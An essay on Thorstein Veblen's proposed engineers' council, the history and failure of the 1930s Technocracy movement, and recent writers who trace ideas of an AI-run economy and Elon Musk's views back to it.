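# Veblen's "soviet of technicians" and the idea of an AI-run economy

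## What Veblen proposed, and how seriously he meant it

The "soviet of technicians" is a council of engineers that would take a country's industry away from its owners and run it to supply goods, without regard to profit. The American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929) outlined it in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), a short book of six essays. "Soviet" is Russian for "council", and Veblen's first readers knew the word from the revolution of 1917. In the 1930s a North American movement called Technocracy built a mass programme on the idea and then collapsed. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the book and the movement as forerunners of an AI-run economy, in which AI systems would make the main decisions about what to produce and who gets it.

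Veblen taught at Chicago and Stanford and became famous with *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), his book on "conspicuous consumption". By then he already held the view on which his later essays rest. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he distinguished "industrial" work, which makes useful things, from "pecuniary" work, which makes money. In *The Theory of Business Enterprise* (1904) he added that businesses lose the benefits of coordination when they compete and tend to produce too little when they combine.

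The six essays came out during 1919 in the magazine *The Dial*, and the publisher reprinted them unchanged. During the war that had just ended, federal boards staffed largely by businessmen had directed much of America's production. Parisi (2020), in *Why is there Socialism in the United States?*, traces the proposal to the war and the Russian Revolution. Wartime planning had shown how closely industries depended on one another, and the revolution made Americans ask what such an upheaval would do to a country that relied on integrated mass production. After the war, factories sat idle despite shortages, workers held large strikes, and officials hunted for Bolsheviks. Veblen mocked the hunt. He told the "vested interests", his name for the owners and financiers who control industry and live on its income, that they had little to fear from agitators and that any threat would come from their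 own engineers.

### Why owners hold back output

Veblen argued that by 1919 the leading industries had grown into one interlocking system. He listed transport, coal, oil, electricity, steel, building materials, textiles, rubber and much of the food trade. Each depended on deliveries from the others, so an obstruction at one point harmed the whole system more than it benefited whoever caused it. He limited the claim to the twentieth century and to these main industries. He also admitted that the system could still absorb a good deal of disruption, but thought its capacity to do so was shrinking as production became more specialised.

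Engineers keep this system running. In *The Captains of Finance and the Engineers*, the third essay, Veblen calls them the "general staff" of industry and explains how they lost control of it. In the early machine age, the same man often designed the equipment, managed the shop and handled the finances. As industry grew, these jobs were divided among different people. Engineers worked out a plant's capacity, and business managers made the final decision on how much of it to use. Later, investment bankers, who were even further removed from production, took over the financial side. Veblen thought the owners contributed nothing by this point. He saw the technical knowledge that made industry productive as a common inheritance, and argued that the public had paid to raise and train the people who used it.

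Veblen accused the owners of sabotage, using the word in an older sense to mean going slow or deliberately holding back production. He borrowed his definition, the "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", from the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. By this definition, workers practise sabotage when they strike, employers when they lock workers out or run a plant at half speed to keep prices up, and governments when they impose a protective tariff. Veblen insisted that he was not accusing anyone of bad morals. Under the price system, his name for an economy in which prices and private profit steer production, a manager who ignored profit and just met the community's needs would go bankrupt.

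Bankruptcy matters to the argument because of how companies raised capital. After some good years, a company would treat its high earnings as permanent and issue securities against them. It then owed the holders a fixed income, which it could pay only if earnings stayed high. Veblen concluded that managers had little choice but to keep prices up, and that the surest way to do so was to limit supply.

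An example with invented figures shows how restricting output can raise profit. One company supplies a whole market, and if it offers Q units, they sell at a price of P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make, and the plant can produce 80. Profit is (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q, which is largest at Q = 40. The company therefore makes 40 units, sells them at 60 and earns 1,600, with half its plant idle. At full capacity it would sell 80 units at 20 and earn nothing. Veblen blames the owners for the loss of the other 40 units, for which buyers would have paid between 20 and 60 each, more than they cost to make. The example also illustrates his point about securities. If the company has promised its investors 1,600 a year, it cannot safely make even 50 units, because the price would drop to 50 and the profit to 1,500.

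The example needs a single seller, or several acting as one. Real rivals would undercut each other until the price came close to 20, so an economist of the time could have answered Veblen that the remedy was more competition. Against this, Veblen held that output had outgrown the open market decades earlier, and that business had turned to combination and restriction. He also counted competition among the wastes, because it led companies to duplicate each other's work and obstruct each other's supplies. The example does favor the engineers in one way, because full capacity happens to be the right amount. If the plant could have made 100 units, running it at full capacity would have produced 20 that buyers valued at less than their cost, so engineers aiming for maximum production would also need to know when to stop.

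Veblen promised much more than the doubling of output in the example. With a free hand, he wrote, engineers could raise production to "some 300 per cent, to 1200 per cent, of the current output", or three to twelve times as much. He gave no source and called the matter an open secret. He was more careful in the fifth essay, *On the Circumstances Which Make for a Change*, where he put current output at "something appreciably less than one-half" of what the existing equipment could make, close to the figure in the example. He added that about half of this output went on wasteful superfluities. Together, the two fractions imply roughly four times as many useful goods, because only 50 of every 100 units made now are useful, and the same equipment could make 200 useful ones. That is enough for the bottom of his range. Veblen never did the calculation, but a twelvefold gain would have to come from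 better methods, or from trades in which selling a thing cost many times more than making it.

### The council and its powers

Veblen set out the plan in the last essay, *A Memorandum on a Practicable Soviet of Technicians*. He began with the job he thought business did worst, allocating power, equipment and materials among the main industries. He reasoned that whoever allocates these things must control the railways that carry them, and that whoever controls the railways largely controls the delivery of finished goods. He therefore proposed a "loosely tripartite executive council" of "resource engineers" and equally competent people from transport and distribution. The council would be small, with a large advisory staff. It would consult spokesmen for the various branches of industry and work through sub-centres and local councils.

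Veblen thought the soviet of technicians would also need "production economists" to advise the engineers, as lawyers advise diplomats. He did not believe that engineers understood how an economy behaves as a whole, and he wrote that few of them had tried to learn. In his view, most economists would not qualify because they had studied finance and salesmanship instead of production.

Veblen barred anyone trained for business, or experienced in running a large one, from every responsible post. He worried less about their loyalty to the owners than about their habits of thought. They could judge a use of resources only by its profit, a measure the new order would not use. His evidence was the war, when business men ran the production boards and made the record "an amazing comedy of errors". But he conceded in the same passage that output per worker had risen under those boards, and he credited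 technicians whom the managers had been too busy to restrain. On that reading, almost nothing that happened in the war could have counted against him, and a defender of the business men could use the same facts to argue the opposite.

Veblen's plan would abolish absentee ownership by decree. He defined this as owning industrially useful property without habitually working with it. The definition covers all corporate property, and even a man who works in his own shop is an absentee owner if he employs someone else there. A household that uses its own property without hired help is exempt. The new authorities would cancel all corporate securities, partnership agreements, debts and any other paper that gives title to property not in its owner's hands. Veblen held that this would destroy nothing real, because the factories and skills would remain and only a "legal make-believe" would be gone.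 He called the suffering of people who lived on investments a side issue and offered them no compensation.

The outline leaves large gaps. Veblen described the soviet as "self-selected, but inclusive", so the public would not elect its members, and he gave no procedure for removing them. He wanted accounts kept in "tangible performances" instead of prices, but he proposed no unit for them and no rule for choosing between, say, more houses and more railway wagons. He said economists and engineers would first have to survey the country's resources, measure the waste and draw up organisation tables for each industry, but nobody had begun this work.

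### The strike and its conditions

In Veblen's proposal, the engineers would take power by going on strike. He called this a "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", the same phrase he had used for the owners' restriction of output. The strikers would be a minute fraction of one per cent of the population, but they could bring industry to a halt within a few weeks. He expected no fighting unless the old order started it, and thought it more likely that the owners would reluctantly step aside once they could no longer control industry.

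Stopping industry is much easier than running it, and Veblen set two conditions for running it that summaries of the book tend to omit. The engineers would need "the tolerant consent of the population at large" and the active backing of trained workers in transport and the main industries. Without both, he wrote, they would be "substantially helpless to set up a practicable working organization", and the strike would bring only a period of hardship. Any move therefore had to wait for a long campaign to explain the case to the public and for an understanding between engineers and workers, who at the time had little contact with each other and even less sympathy.

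He was strict about this because of what he saw in Russia. The Soviet government had survived war and blockade, he argued, largely because Russia was not yet an industrial country and its villages could feed themselves when the factories stopped. American towns could not, so a new regime that failed to deliver goods even briefly would fall at once. American revolutionaries would therefore have to manage production better than the owners from the first day. Veblen thought the trade unions could not do that. He regarded the American Federation of Labor, the main union body, as one more vested interest, which existed to bargain and did not know how to run an industry.

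By Veblen's own account, none of the conditions held in 1919. The public admired business men and thought of technicians as "a somewhat fantastic brotherhood of over-specialized cranks". The engineers mostly agreed with the public. They were well paid and worked in isolation from one another, and the younger ones deferred to older colleagues who had long since adopted their employers' outlook.

### Call to action or analysis

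Readers have disagreed ever since about what Veblen intended. Knoedler and Mayhew (1999), in *Thorstein Veblen and the Engineers*, reject the usual view that Veblen's book seriously predicts a revolution led by engineers and that he was offering himself as its organiser. His earlier work had been detached, so interpreters who held this view attributed the change to the progressive engineers he met at the New School for Social Research in New York just after the war.

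A good deal of evidence supports the usual view. Veblen wrote in the third essay that engineers were becoming "class-conscious" and were "in a position to make the next move", and he named their imagined council after the Russian soviets of workers and soldiers. He knew people who might have acted on the proposal, among them Howard Scott, whose Technical Alliance was a forerunner of the Technocracy movement. Parisi, citing the historian Edwin Layton, finds that the proposal owed much to Henry Gantt, a leading theorist of scientific management, and to a group of rebels in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Gantt's demand was milder, since he wanted business to accept a duty of service, whereas Veblen wanted to cancel its shares.

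The sociologist Daniel Bell also took the proposal at face value, and in 1963 he accused Veblen of elitism. Parisi disagrees, arguing that Veblen's engineers stand for practical know-how shared by everyone in production and would lead a process in which the other producers take part, rather than claim power as superior minds with neutral knowledge. The condition about workers' support partly backs Parisi. But Bell is still partly right, because although workers could withhold their support, they would not sit on the council or choose who governs.

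Knoedler and Mayhew argue that Veblen's view of technicians had not changed. He had written about them in much the same terms in 1900 and 1904, and engineers had been making similar arguments since the 1880s. The activity at the New School came late in a movement that Veblen must have known was fading. They see the book as a semi-popular restatement of an old argument by a man still reporting on the American economy from a distance.

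Stabile reaches a related conclusion in *Veblen and the Political Economy of the Engineer* (1986), which asks why so radical a thinker would side with so conservative a profession. He argues that the engineers had developed these ideas before Veblen did. Their work inside corporations had convinced them that business methods were bad for production. They devised scientific management as a cure for the single firm and later extended it to society, with labour's cooperation, and Veblen wrote a more systematic version of their ideas. In *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy* (1987), however, Stabile finds that Veblen's earlier books looked to industrial workers as the agents of reform and his later ones to engineers, each time in response to a group that had become active. This fits awkwardly with Knoedler and Mayhew's picture of continuity, but both accounts can be right if Veblen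 kept the same theory while looking for someone new to carry it out. Bazelon (1967) took the engineers least literally, remarking in a book review that for Veblen "the engineers were a metaphor".

Veblen's own words support the analysts on timing. He opens the last essay by stating that "there need be no fear, and no hope" of an effective overturn in America. He repeats "just yet" five times in that essay, and the book ends with it. In the fifth essay he calls a soviet of technicians "at the most a remote contingency". He was also unsure that it would work, writing of the engineers that "the best they can do may not be good enough".

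Veblen's reassurances that no revolution was coming are hard to take at face value because they are plainly sarcastic. He comforts "apprehensive" owners while explaining in some detail how to dispossess them. He had also complained in the first essay about wartime censorship of the mails, and a magazine writer in 1919 had reason to present a plan for revolution as proof that none was coming. But the specific obstacles he described were real. The engineers were loyal to their employers, the unions had other aims, and the public sided with business. He called absentee ownership "noxious to the common good" and left little doubt that he wanted it to end. The most natural reading is that he meant the plan as a serious account of what a revolution would require, but did not expect the engineers of his day to attempt one.

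## How the Technocracy movement used the idea, and why it failed

The first group to take up Veblen's proposal, the Technical Alliance, formed in New York while his essays were still new. Its leader was Howard Scott (1890–1970), a largely self-taught engineer. Its members, about seventeen in all, included the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz, the physicist Richard Tolman, the architect Frederick Ackerman and the accountant Stuart Chase. Johnston (2017), in *Technological parables and iconic illustrations*, says Scott co-founded the Alliance in 1919, while Adair (1970), in *The Technocrats 1919-1967*, dates its start to the autumn of 1920.

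Accounts of Veblen's part differ more seriously. The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0*, a 2026 essay, describes him as a founding member and the group's "intellectual anchor". Adair quotes two statements by Veblen's colleague Leon Ardzrooni that seem to conflict. In a 1934 article, Ardzrooni wrote that Veblen had the idea of gathering young economists, engineers and technicians as the nucleus of a soviet of technicians. But earlier, when the Alliance printed a prospectus naming Veblen, Ardzrooni had told a friend that the organisers had never consulted most of the people they listed, and that Veblen had given them "a calling down" for it. This earlier remark is better evidence because Ardzrooni made it at the time. Both statements could be true if Veblen wanted such a group but never agreed to join Scott's.

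Veblen and Scott knew each other. Scott took part in a course that Veblen and Ardzrooni taught at the New School in autumn 1920. The friend to whom Ardzrooni sent the prospectus was Guido Marx, whom Veblen had brought from California to lecture there. Marx could not believe that Scott was a trained technician and advised Veblen to keep away from him. Scott later claimed that he had worked out his ideas without Veblen. In *Technocracy*, the first half of a hostile socialist critique, Temple (1944) accepts that this may be true. Even so, Technocracy Inc.'s *Introduction To Technocracy* (1933) included a note on Veblen's work.

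The Alliance began the survey of resources and waste that Veblen had called for. It studied industrial waste, coal, milk distribution and luxuries, and reported on the lumber industry for the Industrial Workers of the World. In May 1921 a committee of members asked Scott to account for the group's money and hand over the books. He refused, and the Alliance broke up.

### Columbia and the split of 1933

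Scott spent the 1920s in Greenwich Village, arguing that industry should measure its output in energy. The Depression gave him a much larger audience. In 1932 he and a few former members revived the Alliance's survey as the Committee on Technocracy, using vacant rooms at Columbia University with the support of Walter Rautenstrauch, the head of industrial engineering. They planned about 3,000 charts tracing a century of American production, employment and energy use, and had finished about 150 when The New York Times reported on the project in August. According to the technocrats, charts that ran only to 1920 had already pointed to a crash in 1930.

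William H. Smyth, a Californian engineer, coined the word "technocracy" in 1919, before the Committee was formed. He used it for a plan in which experts would reorganise the nation's resources "to effect the will of the people". Scott's followers kept the central role for experts but dropped the aim of carrying out the popular will.

For a few months, public interest in the subject was intense. One West Coast publisher sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet on it in two days, and Viking Press reprinted several books by Veblen, who had died in 1929. The Committee could not keep up with the demand for information, its members disagreed about Scott, and in January 1933 it split. Scott and the geophysicist M. King Hubbert incorporated Technocracy Inc., while the writer Harold Loeb led a rival Continental Committee on Technocracy, which collapsed in 1936.

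Scott's organisation, Technocracy Inc., set out its full programme in the *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), a textbook that names no author but owes much to Hubbert. Its 22 lessons begin with matter, energy and engines, and do not cover the design of a new society until Lesson 21. The *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010) reproduces that lesson with a few later additions.

### From Veblen's council to the Technate

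The technocrats accepted Veblen's central claims that American industry produced far less than it could, that business stood in the way, and that only technicians understood the machinery well enough to run it.

Veblen had blamed the owners for this problem, but the technocrats put more emphasis on machines. They argued that making more goods had once taken more hours of work, so wages could distribute what industry made. Now output was rising while hours fell, and a system that paid people for their hours would leave them unable to buy the goods, whoever owned the factories.

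This led them to widen the meaning of "price system". As Temple pointed out, Veblen had used the term roughly as a synonym for capitalism. Scott also applied it to ancient Egypt, feudal Europe and socialism, and the movement told its writers not to mention capitalists at all. The argument therefore no longer included Veblen's main target, the absentee owner, or the allies he considered indispensable. Veblen had thought the engineers helpless without trained workers, but Scott wrote in 1933 that technology had "swept away the human worker". Scott also rejected the "production economists" whom Veblen wanted as advisers, because he regarded economics as meaningless.

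Instead of Veblen's small council, the technocrats proposed the Technate, a single organisation that would run all of North America. They divided the economy into 50 to 100 "functional sequences", such as transport, steel, textiles, education and public health. The directors of these sequences, together with those for research, the armed forces, foreign relations and social relations, would form a Continental Control of about 100 people. The Control would choose one of its members as Continental Director, whom it could overrule or remove only by a two-thirds vote.

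Superiors would fill every other post. When a sequence lost its director, the officers one rank below would nominate candidates and the Control would choose one. People would keep their posts until they retired, died or moved to another job. The technocrats also proposed replacing states and provinces with numbered rectangles bounded by lines of latitude and longitude. New York would lie in division 7340. They said that democracy and human equality had nothing to contribute to the design.

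The technocrats' model was the Bell Telephone system, where some 300,000 people kept a vast network running and nobody elected the engineers. Managers who knew a job appointed people to do it, and a bad appointment soon showed because the telephones stopped working. This is a reasonable way for a company to choose a wiring diagram, since an experiment can settle the matter. It is much less convincing as a way to run a continent, because no experiment can settle whether people need more houses or more railway wagons, and competent engineers could disagree about it indefinitely. Bell's engineers also answered to shareholders and paying customers, whereas the technocrats regarded shareholders as dispensable and put no other outside body in their place.

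Technocracy Inc. ran itself in much the same way. Its by-laws defined the duties of many officials but included no procedure for choosing the leader, according to *A Totalitarian Fantasy*, the second half of Temple's (1944) critique. When a reporter asked Scott how he had become chief, he replied, "I got here first." In 1939 the organisation adopted a uniform, a grey business suit with standard accessories, and members saluted Scott at meetings.

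### How energy certificates would work

The movement's most original addition to Veblen was a proposal to replace money with energy, which gave his accounts the unit they had lacked. The technocrats reasoned that every process uses some energy and that engineers can measure how much.

The technocrats argued that money would wreck a planned economy even if planners issued exactly enough of it. Suppose the Technate made 200 billion dollars' worth of goods in a year and gave the public 200 billion dollars. Prices might rise before people had spent it all. Some people would save part of their share, so goods would pile up and factories would slow down. Others would get hold of their neighbours' money and eventually buy control of industry. They designed the energy certificate to make all of this impossible.

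The Continental Control would first decide how much energy the continent could use over the next two years. It would then subtract the energy needed for new factories, roads, houses, hospitals, schools, local transport and the care of children. All adults would receive equal shares of the remainder for life, whether or not they worked. For example, if the budget were 1,000 units and 400 were subtracted, ten adults would get 60 units each.

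Every product would carry an energy cost in the same units. Planners would calculate it by dividing the energy a factory used in a given period by the number of items it made. A factory that used 2,300 units to make 100 pairs of shoes would charge 23 units a pair. The technocrats left human effort out of the calculation because it made up less than 2 per cent of all the energy consumed.

*The Energy Certificate* (1938), a Technocracy Inc. pamphlet that Harold Fezer adapted from his 1937 magazine article, uses one purchase as an example. A blast furnace worker with 13,090 units left buys a pair of shoes for 23. He signs a blank certificate from his booklet. The shop punches it with the cost, the time and a code for the exact style of shoe, and a machine enters his new balance of 13,067 on the next certificate. The used certificate is now void and does not become income for the shop, as a banknote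 would, so the units disappear when he spends them. Nobody else can use the certificate, because it identifies him by registration number, sex, age group, district and job.

Planners would then use the spent certificates to decide what to make. Machines with photoelectric cells would read the holes, and headquarters would receive running totals for every product by region, occupation, age and sex. If people bought more shoes, the leather industry would make more. The technocrats compared this to the panel of meters in a power station.

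The energy budget set a maximum that production did not have to reach. If the Control allowed for the energy in four billion tons of coal, and people bought goods that took only three billion tons to make, the remaining billion would stay in the ground. Unspent units would expire at the end of the period, so nobody could save up claims that might upset the next plan.

Technocracy Inc. presented the certificate as a substitute for the ballot, through which citizens could express their wishes directly and continually. Citizens could have used it to choose goods such as shoes and shirts, but the directors would have settled the deductions before anyone received a share. People could have bought rides in a car, but not a car or other machine. The pamphlet lists tracing a person's movements across the continent through their purchases as one of the system's uses for officials. It also acknowledges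 that certificates would not suit a society "operating under scarcity conditions". By assuming there is no scarcity, it avoids much of the dispute over whether energy can replace prices.

### Why the movement failed

Public interest in the Technocracy movement collapsed early in 1933, but the organisation survived. Adair puts its peak membership between 1938 and 1940, and Johnston traces its history into the internet age.

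Membership figures are little help. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* estimates that technocracy clubs may have had as many as a quarter of a million members in early 1933. novum's *welcome to the technocracy* also gives "hundreds of thousands" by that year, but The Brooklyn Rail uses the same phrase for the late 1930s. Neither American Heritage nor The Brooklyn Rail gives a source for its number. Many of the early clubs also had no tie to Scott, so their members can't all be counted as his followers.

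Scott himself did much to cause the collapse of 1933. He had little formal education, and American Heritage, drawing on the historian William Akin, reports that a government inquiry had found "gross waste" and shoddy workmanship in his main engineering job, a wartime nitrates project. Some of his evidence was also misleading. He liked to cite a machine that laid eight miles of road a day with two workers, but he left out the 35 trucks needed to supply it and the large gang of labourers who built its feeder lanes.

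On 13 January 1933, Howard Scott tried to answer his critics in a speech at the Hotel Pierre in New York, before 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists and a national radio audience. He rambled, predicted that things would get worse and offered almost no detail. Within days, Columbia's president and Rautenstrauch dissociated the university from him.

The press had turned against Scott before he gave the speech that later writers often blame for the movement's collapse. Adair reproduces a count by Henry Elsner of articles for and against technocracy. The New York Times printed 10 in favour and 17 against in the three weeks to 14 January, then 8 in favour and 21 against in the next two weeks. In the Detroit News, the count before the speech was already 4 in favour and 17 against. Reporters had started asking questions as soon as they had findings to examine, and the speech made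 matters worse.

Some historians blame the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's recovery programme, and Temple also thought it drew attention away from the movement. The New Deal better explains why the public did not come back than why the movement first collapsed, because Roosevelt took office only in March 1933. It offered people immediate relief without a revolution. It also drew away several advocates of the old Technical Alliance, who later took posts in Roosevelt's administrations.

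Most engineers stayed away from the movement. The American Engineering Council accused the technocrats of using questionable data, and The Brooklyn Rail reports that the members included few engineers or scientists but many artists and writers. This weakness was more serious than it would be for most movements because Veblen's plan depended on people who could stop industry, and a group of enthusiasts could not.

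Akin rejects the New Deal explanation and argues that the technocrats failed because they never developed a workable political theory for bringing about the change they wanted. The movement's publications support him. Its writers held that the price system would break down by itself, that Technocracy Inc. should train its members for that day, and that reforms in the meantime were pointless. In the *Study Course* they expected the organisation's local branches to become the continent's government "spontaneously". Scott rejected elections and did not organise a strike. Adair compares the technocrats to religious groups that await the end of the world, and argues that people who think a revolution is certain and close have little reason to work for it.

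Adair compares Technocracy with Social Credit for another purpose, but the comparison also supports Akin's explanation. The Social Credit movement in the Canadian province of Alberta had economic ideas almost as eccentric as Technocracy's, yet it ran candidates and won the provincial election of 1935. One case cannot prove much, and Social Credit had a gifted radio speaker in William Aberhart. But its victory suggests that odd ideas and hostile experts were not enough to keep a Depression-era movement out of power.

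Fear of dictatorship probably also limited the movement's appeal, though it is hard to say by how much. Weber (1942) compared Scott's appeal to Hitler's, and Temple called the programme fascist. He cited the uniforms and salutes, by-laws that barred "aliens and Asiatics" from membership, and a demand that the government abolish all foreign-language periodicals. Technocracy Inc. always described itself as anti-fascist. Temple wrote as a partisan, and too late to have caused the decline, but his main objection does not depend on whether the movement was fascist. He argued that a promise of plenty is worth little if people have no control over those who hand it out, and nothing in the Technate's design addresses this objection.

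Canada made the only direct attempt to suppress the movement when it banned Technocracy Inc. in 1940 for opposing the war. Police arrested several members, including Joshua Haldeman, a grandfather of Elon Musk. Scott had opposed any American part in wars overseas, but after Pearl Harbor he reversed himself and campaigned for "total conscription", under which everyone from 18 to 65 would serve at army rates of pay and give up collective bargaining. Owners would get their factories back six months after the war. By 1942 little of Veblen's programme was left. Canada lifted the ban in 1943 and the movement revived there, which suggests that the ban did it no lasting harm.

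Veblen had foreseen the most important of these obstacles, which was that engineers would stay loyal to their employers. They did so even in the worst depression the country had known. The technocrats also failed to meet his two conditions, the public's consent and the workers' support. They won the public's attention but not its consent, and they dismissed the workers as obsolete. Veblen said less about the danger of a single leader or the fear that unelected rulers would arouse. His plan had no rule for removing its council. The technocrats added a rule for removing their Director, but they gave the vote to the Director's own colleagues.

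Nobody ever put the Technate or its certificates into practice, so the movement failed politically without its economics being tested. But at least one of its forecasts proved wrong. In 1938 Technocracy Inc. announced that research of "mathematical accuracy" showed the price system would reach its limit around 1943. When Temple quoted the prediction in March 1944, American factories were producing more than ever and still paying wages in dollars.

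## Who traces AI-run economies back to Veblen, and on what grounds

Critics of the AI industry have revived interest in the technocrats while looking for the ancestors of the people who now build and sell AI. Most of their claims rest on resemblance. Some rest on evidence that one person read, knew or worked with another, and some on a family connection, because Elon Musk's grandfather was a technocrat. The link from Veblen to Howard Scott's movement is well documented. The two men knew each other, and Temple noted in 1944 that the technocrats themselves traced their ancestry to 1919, the year of Veblen's essays. The evidence linking Scott's movement to AI is much weaker, and many of the writers who make that link leave Veblen out.

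### Writers who name Veblen, and some who do not

The writer Anton Cebalo makes the fullest case that includes Veblen, in a February 2026 essay in The Brooklyn Rail. He calls Veblen "the closest to technocracy's ideological founding father", ahead of an earlier candidate, the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon, whom Daniel Bell called the first technocrat. Cebalo's reason is that technocracy could become a real movement only after modern industry existed.

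Cebalo reduces technocracy to a single belief, that experts can and should count, measure and direct society mathematically. He quotes the claim in a 1933 handbook, *ABC of Technocracy*, that "the working of our great social machine is susceptible to measurement". In his account, the technocrats of the 1930s had neither the instruments nor the engineers to act on this belief. Today's technology companies record what people do online and use the records to persuade governments that the companies can predict and manage social life. His main example is Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the American immigration, defence and tax authorities. Such companies do not need Scott's rallies, because they already have capital and influence.

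Cebalo also draws parallels between the technocrats' writings and those of later technology investors. In 1933 the technocrats offered a plan for when democracy could "no longer cope", and in 2009 the venture capitalist Peter Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Another investor, Balaji Srinivasan, wants the technology elite to found its own territories and imagines their loyal citizens dressed in matching grey. Grey was also the technocrats' colour, though this is probably a coincidence.

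Cebalo draws a more interesting parallel between Thiel's 2014 argument that monopolies drive progress and the technocrats' wish to centralise industry, but it weakens the case for a link to Veblen. Veblen also thought competition wasteful, but he expected a business without rivals to restrict output and keep prices up. Thiel wants the monopolist to keep its profits, whereas Veblen wanted to abolish them so that industry could run at full capacity.

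Cebalo does not claim direct influence. He writes that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and others like him may not know of the old movement. He writes about the people who build AI and says little about an economy in which AI systems make the decisions.

Jańczuk (2026), in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, also names Veblen. She follows the historian Howard Segal in treating *The Engineers and the Price System* as the technocrats' inspiration, and argues that AI has revived their ideas, citing Musk and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Her history is imprecise in places. She dates Scott's founding of the Technical Alliance to the 1930s, which leaves out the years when he and Veblen knew each other. She also describes the owners as giving up their businesses voluntarily, whereas Veblen expected them to yield only after a strike had taken control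 of industry from them.

Political theorists reached the idea of an AI technocracy by another route. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues in three steps. Politics must first settle a society's basic values, the society should then adopt whatever policies serve those values best, and AI may become better than people at finding such policies. He tests the argument on a "magical decision box" that nobody understands but whose decisions have always turned out well. He then considers five objections:

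- people may need political activity in order to flourish;
- a government may lack legitimacy if citizens take no part in it;
- machines have no morality;
- nobody can follow their reasoning;
- nobody is clearly responsible for their mistakes.

Sætra concludes that none of these is fatal if people keep control of society's basic goals, supervise the system and have a backup in case it fails. He makes his case for rule by AI without citing Veblen or Scott, drawing instead on Plato and modern political scientists. His design also differs from theirs because it leaves society's basic goals to citizens or their representatives, whereas the Continental Control would have decided what the continent's energy was for as well as how to use it.

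The economist Glen Weyl also came to AI without drawing on Veblen, but as a critic of technocracy. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), he uses "technocracy" to mean leaving most of government to experts who use formal methods to "optimize" social outcomes, while the public judges only the results. He traces this outlook to Plato's philosopher-kings. He mainly argues that every formal system leaves something out and that its designers are badly placed to notice what. Experts talk to each other in papers, seminars and conversation, but they accept the public's views only as votes, "likes" or purchases, so a warning that doesn't fit one of these forms may reach them too late. Weyl's gravest example is the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, when Stalin's planners dismissed early reports of hunger as nationalist propaganda and punished the people who made them.

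Weyl extends the argument to AI alignment, the effort to make powerful AI systems pursue good goals. He compares it to asking how to ensure that a brilliant dictator serves the public. A democrat would refuse to have the dictator, and Weyl likewise wants institutions that stop any small group or AI system from gaining so much power. He also wants designers to give up some efficiency so that outsiders can understand and criticise a system. He does not discuss energy certificates, but they illustrate his point, because they would have shown planners how many shoes people took without giving anyone a way to object to the plan.

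### Musk, his grandfather and the end of money

Musk is the best test of these claims because he has a family tie to the movement and has made predictions that sound like its programme. His maternal grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, was a chiropractor who lost his Saskatchewan farm in the Depression and became the leader of Technocracy in Canada. The historian Jill Lepore tells his story in *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk* (2025). When Canada banned Technocracy Inc. in 1940, Haldeman took out a newspaper advertisement calling it a "national patriotic movement". American officials then turned him back at the border on his way to a speaking tour, and a Canadian court sentenced him to a fine or two months in jail. He later became national chairman of the Social Credit Party and moved to South Africa in 1950.

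Lepore argues that many of Musk's ideas about politics, government and economics resemble Haldeman's. She finds precedents in technocratic manuals of the early 1930s for much of what Musk attempted at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office he led in 2025. The technocrats wanted to close overlapping agencies and thought that "90 percent of the courts could be abolished". They also planned to do away with banks, and in 1999 Musk started X.com to transform banking. Lepore discusses Scott and his movement but does not mention Veblen.

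Lepore's parallels vary in strength. The one about government agencies is close, but starting an online bank differs from abolishing banks. Some of her other examples come from Haldeman's years in South Africa, long after he had left the movement. These include his call for a "watchdog financial agency" and his warnings about "mass mind conditioning", which she compares with Musk's talk of a "woke mind virus". Haldeman died in 1974, when Musk was two, so any influence must have come through relatives or later reading. Lepore does show that the family kept his memory alive. One of Musk's uncles wrote an article crediting Haldeman with "national and international stature as a political economist".

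In a 2025 essay, Dafydd Townley, who teaches international security at the University of Portsmouth, infers from the same family tie only that Musk probably knows about the movement. He names Smyth and Scott as its sources and leaves out Veblen, and he dates the Technical Alliance to 1932, three years after Veblen's death. Townley sees a resemblance to the movement in Musk's enthusiasm for automation, and he thinks AI and big data have reopened the debate about rule by experts. But he also quotes Musk defending DOGE in the name of "rule of the people", a defence that Technocracy Inc. would have rejected.

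Slobodian and Tarnoff (2026) open the first chapter of *Muskismus*, the German edition of their book *Muskism*, with an article that Haldeman wrote for *Technocracy Digest* in 1940. They describe the technocracy movement's plan to replace money with energy units and to limit work to people aged 25 to 45, for four hours a day and four days a week. They say Musk is not a systematic thinker, and they ask what he is a symptom of rather than presenting him as the heir to a doctrine. Public Seminar (2026) describes their account as running from apartheid South Africa to Silicon Valley. Slobodian and Tarnoff model the term "Muskism" on "Fordism", the system of mass production and mass consumption that Henry Ford came to represent. In their account, Muskism promises people and states independence through technology but makes them depend on Musk, who owns it.

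Musk comes closest to the technocrats when he talks about money. In late 2025 he said that "energy is the true currency". In June 2026 he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that money "will stop being relevant" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*). He expects AI and robots to make so much that they run out of things to do for people. Output would outgrow the money supply, and prices would fall.

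Falling prices alone would not make money irrelevant. Economists relate money to prices by the identity M × V = P × Y, where M is the amount of money, V is how many times a year people spend it, P is the price level and Y is output. If output rises tenfold while M and V stay the same, prices fall to a tenth and each dollar buys ten times as much. A person with a million dollars can still buy a thousand times as much as a person with a thousand. Money would lose its purpose only if goods became free, or if people used some other rule to share out whatever was still scarce.

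The technocrats had such a rule. Their certificates would have given every adult an equal share of the energy budget, and nobody could have saved, lent or sold that share. Musk proposes a "universal high income", but companies can own and sell the energy that he calls a currency. If energy stays scarce enough to serve as a currency, the owners of power stations will have a claim on everyone else, which the certificates were meant to prevent.

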